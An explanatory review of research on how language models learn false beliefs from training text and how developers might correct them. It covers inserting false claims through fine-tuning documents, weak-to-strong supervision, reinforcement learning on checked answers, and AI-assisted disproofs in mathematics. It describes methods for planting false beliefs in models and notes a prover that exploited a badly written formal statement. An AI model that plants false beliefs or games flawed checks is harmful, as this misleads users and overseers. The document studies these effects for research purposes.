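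Stating the correct facts, such as the name of the real winner, helped more than a bare warning, but it helped least with the more plausible claims. Writing new documents with the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best. The 7% belief rate came from a claim that an invented person was a dentist. After training on many statements that he was not a dentist, the model still sometimes completed a sentence about him with "dentist". When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the training loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

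Other kinds of qualification also had little effect. A smaller Qwen model learned claims about as thoroughly when the documents labelled them as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, as when they had no label. Belief in the claims rose from 12% to over 97% in every version. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations in which an AI behaved badly, each with a warning that models should not behave that way. Some of the models, but not all, still picked up the bad behaviour.

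Mayne and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn to predict the marked documents without believing the claim. They fine-tuned one on the documents together with answers that denied the claim. It learned to predict the documents as well as before while still denying the claim. But when they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim. Training can therefore reach a solution in which the model disbelieves the claim, but it doesn't stay there, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

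In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, one approach did prevent models from believing a false claim. The researchers trained the models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the models no longer stated the claim as fact. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role. The same instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

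### Does this happen in pretraining?

These experiments fine-tuned finished models on many documents about a single claim. Pretraining might work differently, because it mixes each claim with an enormous amount of other text. A model that ignored warnings and fictional settings would then predict much of that other text badly. Models do learn that Harry Potter is a fictional character, even though the novels never say so. If Joshi and colleagues are right that models infer what kind of author they are reading, that inference could also help models keep false claims separate from true ones.

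The Harry Potter example is less decisive than it seems, because a great many documents describe him as a character in a series of books. Those documents are more like the denials within a sentence, which did work, than like a warning above a false story. Mayne and colleagues also argue that if models learn during pretraining to discount unreliable text, the habit must be weak or narrow, since it didn't protect them during fine-tuning. In a small experiment, they tried to teach models what the warnings meant by including other claims with the same kind of warning, and got mixed results.

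Retracted papers might provide a test of whether models ignore such notices in ordinary training data, because many carry a retraction notice at the top. In rough early checks, the same team found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the study itself. This would be expected if models ignored the notices when learning the papers' conclusions. However, the training data probably also contained copies of the papers from before their retraction, as well as other articles that relied on them.

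The timing of training does affect some false beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that fine-tuning a finished model on invented documents can make it treat unrelated inventions as real. After this fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. In a separate comparison, they introduced the documents before the model learned to follow instructions. Its belief in unrelated inventions was only five percentage points higher than that of a model that never saw the documents. But its belief in the companies and people described in the documents was about as strong as that of a model trained on them later.

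Early training therefore seems to limit the side effects of false documents without preventing belief in their claims. Nutter and colleagues did not report a test of warnings in early training, so the main question remains open. Answering it would take pretraining runs that include documents about many invented claims, some with warnings and some without.

Until then, rewriting false text is safer than putting a warning above it. For example, "Biologists once thought that humans had 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46" contains the denial and the right answer in one sentence.

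### How deep an inserted belief goes

A model might repeat a claim from its fine-tuning documents without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims, from plausible recent events to obvious absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

Models applied the plausible claims in other tasks. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. Most of the false beliefs persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a debate. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F,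 but its answer was still 450°F.

Models learned absurd claims less robustly. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The researchers also trained probes to separate false claims from true ones. The probes detected most of the inserted claims, but not the most plausible ones.

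Developers could use the same method to insert corrections. *Believe It or Not* tests what makes it effective. The method works better when the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly. Using many kinds of document barely changes a model's answers to direct questions, but strongly affects whether the model applies the belief elsewhere. Naming famous institutions as sources has almost no effect. The method usually starts to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

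Developers may have the most trouble inserting the corrections they most need. Insertion worked better for claims to which the model assigned a higher probability before training, and a model that has learned a popular error will assign the truth a low probability. But a true correction should fit the other facts the model has learned better than a false claim would. The main tests covered only false claims, so they don't measure how much this would help.

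Developers can also train directly on corrections. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from four families on false claims paired with corrections, which made up 5% to 10% of the training tokens. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 percentage points, and the rate at which the models rejected misinformation rose by 30. Some of the TruthfulQA gain may again come from learning to answer "no".

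### When a student copies its supervisor's errors

Another hope is that a capable model will learn what its supervisors meant to teach without learning their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by having small models label data for larger ones, to study what might happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

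They first trained a small supervisor on correct answers, then fine-tuned a larger student on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they also trained the same student on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

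Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered roughly half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. When predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error in the labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as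 the supervisor's original labels, so it had learned the systematic errors but not the random ones.

In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's opinion. Students then learned to repeat the opinion and recovered 0.2% of the gap instead of about 20%.

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed the loss to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method relies on the student already having learned the right answer. If the student learned a myth in pretraining and the supervisor's labels repeat it, the labels and the confidence reward both reinforce the myth.

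The main reason to be cautious about applying these results to human supervisors is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Burns and colleagues raise this concern because future models will probably represent human behaviour well. Their student models' pretraining data also included human-level work on these tasks. For an error that nearly everyone shares, most of the relevant pretraining data would contain the error.

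Li and Cai describe mathematically which errors a student inherits. For a simple kind of student, the average squared error is

A + E,

where A is the error that would remain even with correct labels, and E is the part of the supervisor's error that the student is able to represent. The student filters out the rest. They give an example in which supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. That would happen if A were 2 and the student could represent 1 unit of the supervisors' error in the first case and 4 in the second. An accurate supervisor can therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose mistakes the student can't reproduce.

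It also helps if the student and supervisor have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. The supervisor corrects some of the student's mistakes, and the student keeps some knowledge that the supervisor lacks. If both learned the same misconception from human text, neither can make up for the other's error.

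In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study supervisors that have learned a misleading pattern, such as telling cows from camels by their backgrounds because most cows in the pictures stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. They prove that with enough labels the student will beat its supervisor if unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets.

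The proof of the favourable result assumes that the supervisor could learn the right rule and makes mistakes only because its data is limited, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that applies a coherent false rule. When the proportions differed, Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, but this would presumably preserve any myth the student was confident of.

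Stopping early can help too. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long. But choosing when to stop requires correct answers to test against. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using a model's internal activity to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust. To reject a shared human error, such a method would need to detect that a label is wrong even though everyone agrees on it.

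### The danger of correcting towards today's consensus

Someone has to decide what counts as an error, and developers will usually follow current experts. The objection is that this preserves the experts' own mistakes. A developer who cleaned a training set in 1950 might have deleted, as a mistake, Painter's remark that the best cells showed 46 chromosomes. The corrected data would have agreed more closely on the wrong count of 48, and a model trained on it would have been less likely to reveal the error.

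Developers can reduce this danger by keeping old and dissenting text along with its date. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) found that putting the date before each text helped models remember facts that change over time. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) describes models trained on 19th-century newspapers marked with their year and, in some cases, their political leaning. Such a model can predict "king" or "queen" according to who was on the British throne that year. A model trained this way could learn that textbooks from 1950 give the human chromosome count as 48 and that later ones give it as 46.

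Keeping the extra text may do little harm if large models tolerate poor data as well as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests. Recording how sure people were is harder. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a label that gave a claim a 3% chance of being true had almost no effect on what the model learned. Putting the doubt into the sentence itself would probably work better, as in "Painter concluded that humans have 48 chromosomes, although he saw only 46 in his clearest cells."

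Recording dates and dissent does not determine which answer a model should give when a user asks how many chromosomes humans have. In 1950, the most recent and most respected sources would have given 48. But the developer would have kept the evidence for 46 and could have retrained the model once better chromosome preparations settled the question.

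## Learning from proofs, experiments and outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check an answer after the model gives it, whereas a developer who corrects training data has to know the right answer beforehand. The check might come from a program that verifies proofs, software tests, a laboratory measurement or the outcome of an event the model tried to predict. None of these depends on how many people believe the answer, so a model trained on them can learn answers that contradict most of its training text.

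### One step of training on checked answers

Suppose that pretraining has taught a model a popular mistake, so that it answers a certain mathematics question wrongly 90% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. One step of training might go like this:

1. The model answers the question ten times, and one of the answers is correct.
2. A checking program gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the other nine a reward of 0.
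3. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.1, from each reward. The correct answer now has a score of 0.9, and each wrong answer has a score of −0.1.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the scores.

If this step multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.5, its probability rises from 10% to about 14%. Repeating the step many times can bring it close to 100%.

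When more people write the wrong answer, the model tries the right one less often, even though the reward doesn't depend on how many people were wrong. If this lowers the probability of the right answer from 10% to 0.1%, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of including it. When all ten are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 63%. Reasoning step by step can also help, because a model may work out an answer that it would rarely give immediately.

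### A conjecture that most specialists believed

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about points in a plane. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

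OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction replaces the grid with points from more complicated number systems, using tools that number theorists already knew.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof and comments by nine mathematicians, which show how widely people had believed the conjecture. Noga Alon calls it the common belief. W. T. Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, writes that "it never occurred to me to try to disprove it." Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into trying to prove it. The belief wasn't universal, since Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample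 and failed.

Mathematicians also had reasons for their belief. Gowers knew that the conjecture would imply a related one. Other mathematicians had since essentially proved the related conjecture, so he expected a proof of the original to follow. OpenAI mentions results showing that the conjecture holds, in a certain sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. This evidence was sound and visible to every specialist, but it supported the wrong conclusion.

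The belief then discouraged people from looking for evidence against it, much as the acid theory of ulcers had. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time its members spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Arul Shankar reports that a large majority of the model's written reasoning was attempts to construct a counterexample. Gowers suggests that AI can pursue unlikely ideas because it doesn't have to ration its time as people do.

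This is the clearest case here of a model departing from a belief that most experts shared, but it doesn't show which part of the training made that possible. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and doesn't say what rewards it used. Human mathematicians checked the argument, and those who had believed the conjecture, or knew that their colleagues did, could follow it and see that it was correct.

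The question also came from people rather than from the model. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts* (Ngo, 2026) reports that two researchers asked it whether the conjecture was correct. The mathematical literature also labelled the claim unproved, whereas biology textbooks stated as fact that humans have 48 chromosomes. Wood adds that one success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof.

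### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends points close enough to it to different places. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one.

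Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm a counterexample that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced on 20 July. It is the map that sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

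2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the first point, the first coordinate of the image is z, which is −1/4. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog, notes that a constant determinant seems to require about 1,300 coefficients to vanish, while a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. In the announcement, Alpöge credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki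 cautions that finding the map took more than a one-line prompt.

Mathematicians had been less united on the Jacobian conjecture. Van den Essen's 1990s survey, *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture*, reports that many people had tried to prove it and that journals had published several false proofs. But Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book saying that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions and suspected it was false in higher ones. The counterexample is in three dimensions, so although it settled a famous question, it probably didn't overturn a consensus. The two-dimensional case is still open.

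### True theorems with faulty proofs

Proof checkers can also find mistakes in mathematics that people already accept. The largest check of this kind so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 24 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

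Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. They also found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion the 1986 proof relied on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

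For 40 years, mathematicians relied on a proof with a false step, although its conclusion was correct. A language model trained on these papers could have learned both the true theorem and the false assertion. The classification is a single example, and an unusually well-studied one, but smaller cases look similar. Wheeler (2024), in "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", relays a report that a mathematician found an error in an old proof while translating it for a computer, and that the repair was quick.

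*Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) concerns a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about the assumption, they replied that "Aumann knows this." An unproved assumption can still be true, but the reply shows how a gap in a proof can survive when each expert trusts that someone else has filled it.

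### Answers wrongly marked wrong

In physics, a model has corrected some of the experts who were testing it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

Astra's score was lower at first. The team then rechecked several answers it had marked wrong, consulted the experts who had set the problems, and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

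The solutions were unpublished and each came from one contributor or a small group, so these were not errors that a whole field shared. The answer key could also contain errors that this process missed. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Some of the experts had used AI tools, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Other tests also contain mistakes of this kind. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed "broken evaluations" among leading benchmarks.

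Some of the other models' mistakes show how published text can mislead. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper instead of the question, a mistake it didn't make without web access. Training that rewards only correct final answers would discourage such copying, since the copied formula gives the wrong number.

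However, *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that getting the correct number does not alone establish that an argument is valid. A model rewarded only for the number may learn a faulty method that happens to work on the training problems.

### False alarms in a search for errors

Developers can also use language models to search published papers for errors, but false alarms may outnumber real finds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers contain a serious error, and a model flags 80% of the faulty papers and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 80 faulty papers and 495 sound ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. If the model flagged only 0.5% of the sound papers, about 62% of its flags would be correct.

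Proof checkers have a milder version of this problem. Lean rejects any step it can't complete, whether the step is false or the author left out something obvious, so people still have to sort typographical errors from serious gaps. Most papers outside mathematics have no such checker, so someone has to redo the analysis or the experiment. The physics test shows that even the expert who set a problem may at first think a correct answer is wrong.

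A model that reads papers is also more likely to catch a slip, such as a wrong sign that the surrounding equations contradict, than a mistake that appears throughout the literature.

### Checks that contain the mistake

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people or models still have to write the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

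Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, so people would soon notice if a formal statement were false. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. The mathematician John Baez describes how Aristotle, a system built by Harmonic, found a trivial proof for one of Erdős's problems by exploiting an error in the problem's formal version. If developers reward a model for such proofs, they teach it to look for badly written statements.

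Long definitions are hard to check by eye. The file that states Axiom's version of the classification draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He still considers a working proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, which is reasonable because a wrong definition would usually make the proof fail.

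The Lean code published with a paper sometimes checks a result other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

Outside mathematics, a check can contain the same error as the training text. Suppose that a model in 1950 gives 46 as the number of human chromosomes in 10% of its answers and 48 in the rest, and that its developer takes the answer key from a textbook that also gives 48. The reinforcement learning step described above would then reward 48 and push the probability of 46, the correct answer that pretraining had preserved, towards zero.

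Checking a model's answers against microscope results instead of a textbook would still reward the same mistake if the laboratory ignored cells with low counts. A measurement can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as medical costs did in the health-care algorithm. And a check can supply the answer that the model is supposed to discover, which was a danger when graders who knew later physics scored GPT-1900.

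### Beliefs without a quick check

Future events are a good check on human opinion because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. Suppose that experts give each of many similar events a 10% chance, but 30% of them happen. One common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that copies the experts receives an average penalty of

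0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25,

while a model that says 30% receives 0.21. Training to reduce the penalty would therefore move the model away from the experts and towards the true rate.

With only a few events, luck can easily hide this difference. It takes more than 80 independent events before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A developer could collect that many weather forecasts in a few months, but forecasts about the effects of a new constitution might take decades to check, and there may never be 80 comparable cases.

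Many medical claims can be checked, but a clinical trial can take years, so trials can't supply thousands of rewards a day as a proof checker can. Claims about history are often checked against other texts, whose writers may have copied from one another. Experiments on social questions may be impossible. A developer can therefore train a model intensively on mathematics and code without directly correcting most of its inherited beliefs about medicine, history and society.

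Practice on checkable problems might still teach a model habits that help elsewhere, such as looking for counterexamples or redoing a calculation. But longer reasoning doesn't automatically make errors more independent, as Althoubi's comparison showed.

### Doubting a consensus without a prompt

None of these results directly tests whether a model will reject an expert consensus when the evidence justifies it. In the mathematical cases, people asked about open problems. In the physics test, Astra didn't see the experts' answers before giving its own. When other researchers gave models a wrong opinion, through a user's suggestion or a persuasive passage, the models often moved towards it.

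A day or two after the Jacobian announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the conjecture was still open, though it offered to look at a source. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, describes an AI that also rejected the news at first. These replies were sensible for models whose training text presumably ended before the discovery. They also show that a model can help find a result without changing the answers that other copies of it give, because using a model doesn't normally alter its parameters.

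The faulty physics solutions could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give a model an expert's solution, ask it to use the result in a further calculation, and see whether it objects without being asked to look for mistakes. They would also have to include correct solutions, because a model that objected to everything would catch every faulty one. To study a consensus instead of one expert's opinion, they could add several papers that repeat the faulty result, along with raw data that contradict it, and vary the number of papers while keeping the data the same.
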